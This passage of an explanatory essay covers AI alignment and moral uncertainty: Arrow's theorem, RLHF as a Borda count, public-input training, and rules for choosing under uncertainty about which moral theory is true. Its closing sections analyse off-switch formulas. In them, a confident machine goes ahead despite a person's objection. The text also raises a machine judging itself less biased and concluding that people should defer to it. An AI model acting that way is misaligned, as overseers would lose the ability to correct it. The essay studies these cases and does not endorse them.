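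Shared principles are most useful for ruling things out. Nearly everyone can agree that a machine shouldn't help with torture, but people with different moralities are much less likely to agree on how Robbie should divide its time between Harriet and strangers in Somalia.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) puts less weight on what people agree about now. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but defeat his purpose. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful machine predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and leave things alone where they conflict or where it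 can't predict them. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

The attraction is that no programmer has to choose the final values, and the errors of one period don't become permanent. If an ancient slave-owning society had built such a machine, it might have predicted that the owners would reject slavery on reflection. But people could reach different conclusions depending on how they were informed, and, as with Harriet's informed preferences, nobody can check the prediction. Yudkowsky later recommended the idea only for builders who were extremely confident they could give a machine a complicated goal. For the first advanced systems, he recommended a more limited task.

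Even this proposal requires choosing whose values to serve. Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them, and each decision can change the answer.

### Voting on what a model should do

Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's views into one decision. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). With three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The procedure must rank A above B if everyone does, its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result.

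Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out fair aggregation. The procedures it covers use only rankings, so they can't reflect that one person cares much more than another. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising escape is to use richer information that makes people's well-being comparable, but this brings back the problem of scale. Designers can also give up one of Arrow's conditions, or rely on some structure in people's views, as when everyone's ideal lies somewhere on a line from left to right.

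Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues apply social choice theory to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They want developers to choose openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One of their proposals is to merge several people's rankings of possible answers into a collective ranking and train the model on it.

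Developers who skip this step are still using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting a single reward model to different people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, in which an answer gets one point each time a person ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Then A scores 120, B scores 140 and C scores 40, so B wins although 60 per cent of people rank A first. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, so whoever writes the candidate answers can affect the result without changing anyone's preferences.

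### Training on a public's judgements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the most widely supported ones. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias in tests.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety, Inclusivity, and Model Behavior* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the public disagrees. The team collected 27,375 ratings of answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, covering toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, and trained several models on them. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Training that kept the disagreements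 among raters reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's verdict. The result shows that how developers combine ratings can matter a great deal, though lower toxicity doesn't mean that the outvoted groups would feel better represented.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If the answers are nearly alike, people can't express their differences by choosing between them. Generating more varied answers helped training methods learn what different groups wanted. The researchers then collected and released almost 200,000 comparisons of answers generated this way.

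### Those who cannot be asked

A survey of preferences can't settle whose preferences should count, because its result may depend on who is included. Russell's first principle counts only human preferences, so animals matter only as far as people care about them. He argues that giving animals weight of their own would mean building machines that care more about animals than people do, which he finds hard to defend. But designers in a slave-owning society who counted only free citizens' preferences could have used the same argument to deny slaves weight of their own, so the preferences of those who already count can't justify leaving others out.

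Animals' behavior provides some evidence of what they want. A hen that pushes open a heavy door to reach a nest shows how much she wants it, even though she can't give instructions or judge a plan. There is no such evidence from people who don't exist yet, so a machine could assume that they will want food, health and freedom much as people do now, but it would be guessing about anything on which generations differ.

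The number of people may also depend on what the machine does. Suppose one climate policy leads to 10 billion people with a utility of 8 each, and another leads to 20 billion with 5 each. The second has the higher total, 100 billion against 80 billion, and the first has the higher average. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to choose between them, because it assumes a fixed population, for which the total and the average always rank options the same way. Maximising the total can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, while maximising the average can favour a tiny population of very happy people. Russell suspects that the theory is missing fundamental axioms, and wants people to find them before they ask machines to make long-term plans.

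## How should anyone act when unsure which moral theory is true?

People have to act before anyone has settled how to value future populations, or how much they owe to strangers and animals. Someone can know every relevant fact about an action and still not know whether it is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Catholic theologians asked from the sixteenth century what to do when Church authorities disagreed, but other philosophers paid little attention to moral uncertainty until the late twentieth.

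*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She can have a pleasant meal out or buy four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows this, but doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. More thought may not settle the question, since equally careful people disagree about it. People also tend to be overconfident. In experiments on factual questions, those who say they are 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and there is little reason to think they do better on moral questions.

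### Right and reasonable

A person's credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. An option is right if no alternative is more choiceworthy according to the true theory. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true also needs another standard. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would choose it.

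The two standards can come apart completely. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The total welfare that matters is then:

| | Chimpanzees don't count | Chimpanzees count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
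| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain it is not the right choice. But each alternative has a 50 per cent chance of being very seriously wrong. Most people would call it reckless to take that risk when splitting the drug avoids it. So the reasonable choice isn't always the one most likely to be right.

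### Following the most credible theory

The rules philosophers have proposed give different answers in the following case. Nora must give a whole legacy to one of three projects. Project x is a clinic. Project y vaccinates livestock, which also protects the families who live with the animals. Project z buys a slaughterhouse and closes it. Nora's credence is 0.59 in a theory that counts only human welfare and 0.40 in one that counts only animal welfare. The remaining 0.01 is in a theory on which killing an animal is an enormous wrong and nothing else matters here.

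| | Human welfare (0.59) | Animal welfare (0.40) | No killing (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: clinic | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| y: vaccines | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| z: slaughterhouse | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to do what the most credible theory recommends. Nora would choose x. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule never requires anyone to compare the stakes of different theories, and that it gives consistent choices over time.

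Choosing whichever option is more likely to be better can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a manager is choosing between job candidates A, B and C. He has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. If he compares two candidates at a time and takes the one who is more likely to be better, he will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could exploit this cycle by getting him to give up something at each step. My Favourite Theory avoids this because he would always use the ranking he has the most credence in, which is C, A, B.

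But Nora ignores how good y is when she chooses x. Option y scores 8 out of 10 on both of the theories she takes seriously, and she would still have to choose x if y scored 9.9.

The rule also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she learns that the human-welfare theory comes in two versions, which differ only in rare cases, and finds them equally plausible. Each version now has a credence of 0.295, so the animal-welfare theory becomes her favourite and, under the rule, she should choose z, even though nothing she learned bears on the legacy.

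Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. This gives the rule a definite meaning, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worse off. The 98 theories differ slightly in the size of that weight, but they all imply that what utilitarianism recommends in this case is wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, she follows utilitarianism and so does something she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

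She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option. This solves the problem because it adds up the probabilities of the 98 theories. For Nora it again picks x, which has a 0.59 probability of being right, against 0.41 for z. It could never lead her to choose y, or Susan to split the drug, because no theory ranks those options first.

### Weighing what is at stake

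Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes account of how much is at stake. If $c_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ according to that theory, the best option is the one with the highest

$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i \, CW_i(a)$$

Ted Lockhart defended a version of this rule in 2000. Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that if your options differ little in value under one theory and greatly under another, you have reason to decide as though the second were true, since you lose little if it is false.

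MacAskill and colleagues argue for the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where expected utility is the standard method. Suppose Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

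It can make sense to give moral claims probabilities even if moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

If Nora takes the scores in the table at face value, her calculation is:

- x: 0.59 × 10 = 5.9
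- y: 0.59 × 8 + 0.40 × 8 = 7.92
- z: 0.40 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 104

She should buy the slaughterhouse. Of its 104 points, 100 come from a theory she is 99 per cent sure is false. Without that theory, y would score much higher than the slaughterhouse.

This sensitivity to stakes also raises the worry that the rule is too demanding. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give much of your income to the very poor is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. If he might be right, and giving is permissible in any case, it seems that everyone should give. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if Singer is wrong, you may have better reasons to spend the money on yourself or your family, so giving has a moral downside. They put the cost of saving a child at about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to keep that sum if paying it gave a drowning child a one in ten chance of rescue,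 but would be less sure if the chance were one in a hundred. MacAskill and colleagues infer that a 10 per cent credence in Singer's view is enough to make giving the reasonable choice, but that a credence below 1 per cent probably isn't.

### When one per cent decides

Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it lets a very improbable theory control a decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the most extreme sense. A theory with any credence above zero, however small, can determine the final ranking if its stakes are high enough, whatever the other theories and options are. In Nora's case, the no-killing theory controls the decision once its score for z is above 392.

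They offer two less fanatical rules. One trims extreme scores before averaging. If Nora ignores the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a total credence of 0.1 at each end, she drops the 10,000 and her totals become 5.9 for x, 7.92 for y and 4 for z, so she chooses y. The other rule compares the options' credence-weighted median scores, which are 10 for x, 8 for y and 0 for z, so she chooses x.

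Both rules have drawbacks. With the median, any theory with a credence above one half determines Nora's choice, however much is at stake on the others, so she is in effect following My Favourite Theory again. With trimming, a small difference in credence can change the decision. If the threshold is 0.1, a theory's most extreme claims have no effect when its credence is 10 per cent, but could determine the decision when it is 11 per cent.

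It is also unclear whether fanaticism is always a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She reads that there are about 10<sup>19</sup> of them, more than a billion times as many as there are people. Their numbers outweigh her tiny credence that they suffer, so she devotes almost all her time and money to helping them. Many people find this absurd, but her doubt is partly about facts, and maximizing ordinary expected utility would lead to the same choice. Nick Beckstead has argued that any rule that avoids such conclusions must be timid, meaning that at some point it rejects a tiny drop in the probability of a payoff no matter how much larger the payoff becomes. If he is right, fanaticism is a problem for decision theory in general, and a rule for moral uncertainty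 can't avoid it without being timid.

### Do the theories share a scale?

Nora's calculation also depended on a point meaning the same in every theory. Within a single theory, choices between gambles can give the numbers a meaning. If a theory rates saving one person for certain the same as a 50 per cent chance of saving two, then saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. But the scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, as they are in Celsius, so multiplying all of one theory's scores by three leaves its recommendations unchanged.

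Rescaling one theory's scores can change the advice for someone who is unsure between theories. Without the no-killing theory, Nora chooses y. She chooses x if she triples the human-welfare scores, and z if she instead multiplies the animal-welfare scores by six. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and it resembles the problem of comparing different people's scales, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

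Some moral views seem easy to compare. Susan's two views agree about the value of Anne's welfare, so she can use that as a common unit. But the result may depend on which value she holds fixed. Suppose she thought it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for half as much as a human's and for twice as much. If she holds the value of a human fixed, a chimpanzee counts on average for 1.25 humans. If she holds the value of a chimpanzee fixed, a human counts on average for 1.25 chimpanzees, even though her credences are the same.

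Other theories have no obvious common ground. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. There seems to be no way to tell which theory gives the choice higher stakes. Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that weighing theories against each other was meaningless and that people should follow the most likely one. Ross thought that without such comparisons there would be no rational basis for most choices, and took this as a reason to believe that comparisons are possible. MacAskill and colleagues would compare stakes where the theories allow it and use other methods where they don't.

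### Giving every theory the same spread

One such method is variance normalisation, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed. It rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then weights the scores by credence as before.

On the human-welfare theory, Nora's options score 10, 8 and 0, with a mean of 6. The distances from the mean are 4, 2 and −6, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 36) / 3 = 18.7, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.32. Dividing each distance by 4.32 gives 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. For the no-killing theory, the standard deviation is about 4,714. The rescaled scores are:

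| | Human welfare | Animal welfare | No killing | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.93 | −1.39 | −0.71 | −0.02 |
| y | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| z | −1.39 | 0.93 | 1.41 | −0.43 |

Nora now chooses y. The no-killing theory has about as much influence as a credence of 1 per cent would suggest, because the rescaling removes its enormous stakes. Lockhart had suggested making the gap between the best and worst options the same size for every theory, which also gives y.

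The method is attractive if the scales can't be compared, because it gives equal influence to theories held with equal credence. If they can be compared, it discards information about the stakes. Suppose Nora's choice is a matter of life and death on one theory, but matters about as much as the colour of an envelope on another. If she equalises the spread across the three projects, both theories count the same. She could instead equalise it across every choice a person might face. A theory would then have more influence over the choices that matter most by its own standards, but she would need a way to survey all possible options.

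The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah awards grants. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans, and he has four applications:

| | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

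Suppose his credence in each view is one half. Without the application to inject rats, variance normalisation would favour eradicating the disease. When he includes it, the −50 widens the spread on the first scale so much that normalising shrinks the differences between the other three projects, and the cash transfers come out slightly ahead. He can avoid this by leaving out of the spread any option that some alternative beats on one theory and at least matches on every other.

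### Theories that only rank

Some theories rank options without any scale for how much better one is than another. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense, on his view, to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. They recommend treating theories like this as voters, weighted by credence, and using the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each alternative it beats and half a point for each tie.

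A judge's choice illustrates the appeal of the Borda rule. She can convict an innocent man, order a retrial or acquit him, but a crowd will riot if she acquits. Her credence is 0.35 in a theory that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retry, acquit. It is 0.34 in one that ranks them retry, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retry, convict. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. Under the Borda rule, she should order a retrial, which no theory ranks last and which scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting.

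For Nora, the scores are:

- x: 0.59 × 2 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.185
- y: 0.59 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995
- z: 0.59 × 0 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.82

She chooses x. The Borda count treats y as halfway between the best and the worst options on both main theories, although y is close to the best on both. Rankings are all the method can use if the theories provide nothing else, but if they provide scores, the method ignores that extra information.

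It also depends on how she divides up her options. Suppose the vaccine charity offers a slightly less efficient version of its programme, worth 7 on both main theories and 0 on the third. Nobody would choose it over y, but y now gets an extra point on both main theories for beating it. The clinic gets an extra point only on the human-welfare theory. The totals are now 1.78 for x and 1.99 for y, so adding an option Nora would never take makes her switch to y.

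### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) set the idea out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their delegates can negotiate, trade votes and propose new options before voting. An option's chance of winning is its share of the votes, so a majority can't guarantee that its choice wins.

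Nora's parliament has 59 delegates for human welfare, 40 for animal welfare and one against killing. If they all vote for their favourites, x has a 59 per cent chance of winning and z has 41 per cent. The expected score is then 5.9 on the human-welfare theory and 4.1 on the animal-welfare theory. If the two large groups agree to vote for y and the remaining delegate still votes for z, y has a 99 per cent chance of winning and z has 1 per cent. The expected scores rise to 7.92 for human welfare and 8.02 for animal welfare.

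So the parliament reaches the compromise without comparing the theories' scales. But the agreement must be binding, because both sides are tempted to break it. If the human-welfare delegates promised to vote for y and then voted for x, for example, their expected score would be 9.1. The lottery is also awkward, because one time in a hundred Nora would close the slaughterhouse because of a theory she hardly believes. Newberry and Ord present the parliament as a family of methods, and different rules for voting and setting the agenda would give different answers. With simple majority voting, for example, the 59 delegates could choose x without negotiating.

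### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a standard solution from game theory, due to John Nash, and choose the option or lottery $a$ with the highest

$$\prod_i \big(CW_i(a) - d_i\big)^{c_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the score, according to theory $i$, of the outcome if the theories fail to agree. Economists call this outcome the disagreement point. Multiplying a theory's scores by any positive number leaves the winner unchanged, so the method needs no common scale.

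Suppose disagreement gives each theory its worst possible score, which for Nora is 0. Each of the three projects scores 0 on at least one theory, so each has a product of 0. A lottery over the projects can have a higher product, and the best one picks y with a probability of about 98 per cent and z with about 2 per cent. The no-killing theory slightly affects the choice but doesn't determine it.

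This result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the theories don't agree. Suppose Nora would then pick a theory at random according to her credences and follow it. She would have a 59 per cent chance of choosing x and a 41 per cent chance of choosing z. Both main theories would prefer y to this lottery, but the no-killing theory would not. The method doesn't allow a deal that leaves any theory worse off than disagreement, so Nora has to keep the lottery because of a theory with a credence of 1 per cent. In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is a fact, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so somebody has to choose it, and no choice is obviously correct.

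The answer can also change when someone considers two decisions together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to the prevention of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but preventing extinction is far better than helping the homeless. Under common-sense morality, killing one is far worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than preventing extinction. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both at once, she should let two die and fund the prevention of extinction, which is nearly the best combination under both theories. Expected choiceworthiness gives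 this second answer whether she takes the decisions one at a time or together, as long as the two issues are morally separate.

Bargaining seems to explain why many donors split their money between causes when they can't decide which matters more. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it can recommend a 60–40 split. But it rates this split no higher than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to one cause and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to the other. Few people who want to split their donations would be as happy with the lottery. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) starts by dividing the person's resources among the theories' representatives in proportion to credence. This works better for money and time than for choices like Nora's, where the representatives have nothing to divide and must find some other trade.

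In an earlier version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than the best version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they treat the question as open.

### Doubt about the rule itself

Nora might accept all these calculations and still not know which rule to use. My Favourite Theory and the Borda count give x, variance normalisation gives y, and expected choiceworthiness on the raw scores gives z. If she needs a rule for choosing between moral theories, she seems to need another for choosing between rules, then another for choosing between those, and so on for ever.

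MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person who can doubt any given rule can't necessarily doubt all of them at once. People have finite minds, and few can even make sense of uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty about how to handle moral uncertainty. They suggest that a person should move up these levels of uncertainty until she reaches a rule she doesn't doubt, then follow it. They admit this is flawed because it never lets her act on a rule she is even slightly unsure of.

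Such a procedure also applies to people who don't accept it, but this is true of any advice. Even "deal with doubt however you like" is a rule that someone could reject. The regress isn't special to morality, because people can doubt whether expected utility is the right way to handle ordinary risks and still choose insurance policies. The regress therefore leaves open that some choices under moral uncertainty are better than others, but it does mean that no rule can guide everyone regardless of what they doubt. Nora will have to rely on her judgement at some point, and given the present arguments, she can't expect every sensible person to stop at the same rule.

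### The case for ignoring moral doubt

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think it is a mistake to seek a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. They think people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever their doubts about it. Their view can allow doubts about facts to matter, because a doctor who doesn't know which disease her patient has may still care about the right thing, his health. But Harman argues that someone who believes a wrong action is required cares too little about whatever makes it wrong, so a man's sincere certainty that cruelty is a duty doesn't excuse him.

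Weatherson adds that good people care about their friends, their promises and other people's suffering, and that someone who cares about "doing right" as such, whatever that turns out to be, has made a fetish of morality. He also points to people who act well while believing they are acting wrongly, such as Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery out of compassion.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. Someone who came to believe that her way of life was harming others, and felt no pull to change it, would lack something important. They also note Weatherson's concession that it is sensible to avoid an action because it might be cowardly or a form of free riding. People who reason this way can then ask how to weigh a risk of cowardice against a risk of unkindness, which requires some of the same methods as handling moral uncertainty.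 A person is excused for acting wrongly only if she has tried seriously to find out what is right, which Susan has done and a fanatic usually hasn't.

Weatherson also argues by analogy with self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks past. So it seems that people don't have to take account of uncertainty about what is good for them, and the same should hold for moral uncertainty. But a visit would take time that Bob could enjoy in other ways. If he had two equally long and pleasant routes home, and only one passed beautiful buildings, it would seem odd for him to choose the other.

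Susan's case is the hardest for the sceptics. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self saying what she will think about chimpanzees after years of reflection. Buying the letter and then acting on it is slightly wrong on both views, because she could have given the whole drug to the correct patient and kept the $5. Buying the letter is plainly sensible, but it would be a mistake if the true theory were the only standard.

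The sceptics are right that every rule in this debate takes a person's credences as given. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a vicious theory may therefore be advised to do something terrible that fits his beliefs perfectly. So a standard of reasonable choice can't replace the standard of right action, and someone who follows it may still be to blame. But the advice to split the drug is useful to Susan, who can't act on an instruction to do whatever is right.

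### Can disapproval come in degrees of belief?

A different difficulty arises if, as expressivists hold, moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval and don't describe moral facts. The rules above need both how confident someone is that an action is wrong and how wrong she thinks it would be. Someone can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and have only a slight suspicion that eating meat is very seriously wrong. Michael Smith pointed out that an attitude like disapproval seems to have only one strength, so it can't easily represent both.

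Expressivists could say that confidence in a moral judgement is belief about some fact, such as what an ideally informed adviser would approve of. But someone could be certain of what the adviser would approve of and still wonder whether it was right. Andrew Sepielli has suggested using an attitude with two parts, so that judging an action wrong is being in favour of blaming people for it. How strongly you favour blame represents your confidence, and how much blame you favour represents how wrong you think the action is. It isn't clear that these are the right quantities, because confidence has a maximum, certainty, and it is hard to say what the greatest possible strength of an attitude would be.

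Until someone solves this problem, expressivists can't simply borrow a formula that multiplies credences by choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues count the problem against expressivism. People are plainly more confident of some moral claims than of others, and an account of moral judgement has to explain this difference even if nobody uses a formula.

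## Is a machine unsure of its purpose morally uncertain?

Robbie doesn't know what Harriet wants, and Nora doesn't know which moral theory is true, but both can choose by averaging. Suppose Robbie has to order dinner for Harriet's guests while she is out. It can order beef or lentils, and it gives two possibilities, A and B, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3:

| | A (0.7) | B (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
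| Beef | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Lentils | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The table could be about Harriet. In A she is happy to serve meat, and in B it would horrify her. The same table could be about morality. In A only the diners' pleasure counts, and in B the animal's suffering counts too. Robbie should order lentils on either reading. In the notation used so far, the two averages are

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(a;\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i c_i\,CW_i(a)$$

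Maximizing expected reward and maximizing expected choiceworthiness are the same calculation if each $\theta$ stands for one moral theory, its probability equals the credence in that theory, and its rewards equal the theory's choiceworthiness scores. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that a machine could then handle moral uncertainty with ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers would multiply each theory's scores by its credence, add them up and train the machine on the total.

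The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to deny that Robbie is morally uncertain. But the basic assistance game rests on three assumptions that may all fail for moral doubt: that all the scores share one scale, that Harriet knows which column is right, and that Robbie can find out by watching her.

### Scores on one scale

Designers of an assistance game write a single reward function with $\theta$ as one of its inputs, which puts every hypothesis on the same scale. Even when all the hypotheses are about one person, her choices don't determine that scale. If the numbers in column B were a tenth of the size, beef would average 6.7 and lentils 4.38, so Robbie would order beef. A perfectly rational Harriet who hated serving meat would make the same choices with either set of numbers.

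The noisily rational model avoids this problem by assuming that Harriet is equally reliable under every hypothesis, so she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. Moral theories can't be compared this way, because we can't tell from anyone's error rate how much is at stake according to utilitarianism compared with a theory of rights.

Deferring to Harriet doesn't always require a common scale. If she knows which column is right and never makes mistakes, letting her choose gives the best result in every column, so Robbie doesn't have to compare them. But if she can be wrong, Robbie needs a common scale to weigh her possible mistakes under one theory against its own under another.

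### When the principal doesn't know either

Harriet is an authority on whether beef would horrify her, but not on whether an animal's suffering matters. If she orders beef, Robbie learns only that she doesn't think the suffering matters much. The off-switch theorem assumes that her choices depend on the quantity Robbie is trying to maximise. If that quantity is moral value, the theorem applies only if her choices depend on what is right.

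Suppose a plan is worth 10 if one moral theory is true and −10 if another is, and dropping the plan is worth 0. The machine thinks the plan is good with probability $p$, which is at least one half. A person judges the plan correctly with probability $r$, whichever theory is true. The formulas of Wängberg and colleagues for a fallible person then become

$$\text{acting: } 10(2p-1) \qquad\quad \text{waiting: } 10\big[pr-(1-p)(1-r)\big] = 10(p+r-1)$$

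When the stakes are equal on both sides, waiting is better only if the person's reliability, $r$, is greater than the machine's confidence, $p$.

Now suppose the person is right only 55 per cent of the time. If $p$ is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5, compared with 5 if she were always right, and the trouble of answering could easily outweigh that benefit. If $p$ is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting only 1.5, so the machine doesn't wait. Even if she objected, its confidence in the plan would only fall from 60 to 55 per cent, and it would still go ahead.

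*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds the same kind of dependence in games where a machine faces adversaries and can consult a person.

One remedy is to ask more people. If 101 people are each right 55 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, which is enough for the machine to wait when $p$ is 0.6. But people take many of their moral opinions from the same parents, schools and laws, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

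### Doubt that watching cannot reduce

Robbie learns something about Harriet's tastes whenever she cooks, but it could watch her for years without learning whether animal suffering matters. If it expected no evidence on that question from any source, it would go back to acting on the average.

Moral doubt is sometimes easier to resolve than this. People change their minds when they notice an inconsistency or imagine themselves in someone else's place. But a machine that can reason about ethics could do this alone. It would have a reason to put off irreversible actions while it thought, but not to leave the decision to anyone else.

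The case for caution may therefore apply to moral uncertainty better than the case for deference does. Russell says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine that knows nothing about people's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give people more options. A morally uncertain machine could have a similar reason to keep options open if someone, possibly the machine itself, might later be better able to choose among them.

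### Taking someone's word for what is right

Philosophers have long argued about whether people should defer to one another on moral questions. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) considers cases where someone accepts a moral verdict without being given reasons for it. It seems fine to rely on a friend about whether animals can suffer, but odd to decide that eating them is wrong just because the friend says so.

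Hills explains the oddity by arguing that a verdict doesn't pass on moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain why, follow other people's explanations and work out what to do in similar cases, and these abilities take practice. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills therefore thinks his action lacks moral worth, although she accepts that people with poor judgement should sometimes do as they are told.

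Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference in general. In one of its examples, Sam sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. This is disturbing because Sam doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, asking is the best thing he could do. In a more ordinary case, a couple ask a friend whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding, because their own interests might bias them. People also ask friends who are better at making a particular moral distinction, as a doctor might ask a more experienced colleague to look at an X-ray.

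Most of Hills's worry doesn't apply to a machine like Robbie, because nobody builds it to perform morally worthy actions. The guests are no worse off if it treats them well only because Harriet told it to. But a machine that has learned verdicts without the reasons for them may judge a new case wrongly.

Sliwa's defence creates a harder problem, because it supports deferring to people who are less biased or more discerning than oneself. A household robot may have good reason to trust people about whether a remark is rude. But people are more like the couple planning their wedding when the question is whether animals count morally, because they benefit from one of the answers. A machine that considered itself less biased than people could conclude that they should defer to it.

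Hills points out that there are no accredited moral experts, and that widespread disagreement should lower our confidence in anyone's moral judgement, including our own. A machine should apply this to itself. If disagreement lowers its confidence in a plan from 90 per cent to 55, it is worth waiting for the judgement of a person who is right only 60 per cent of the time.

### What would the machine be uncertain about?

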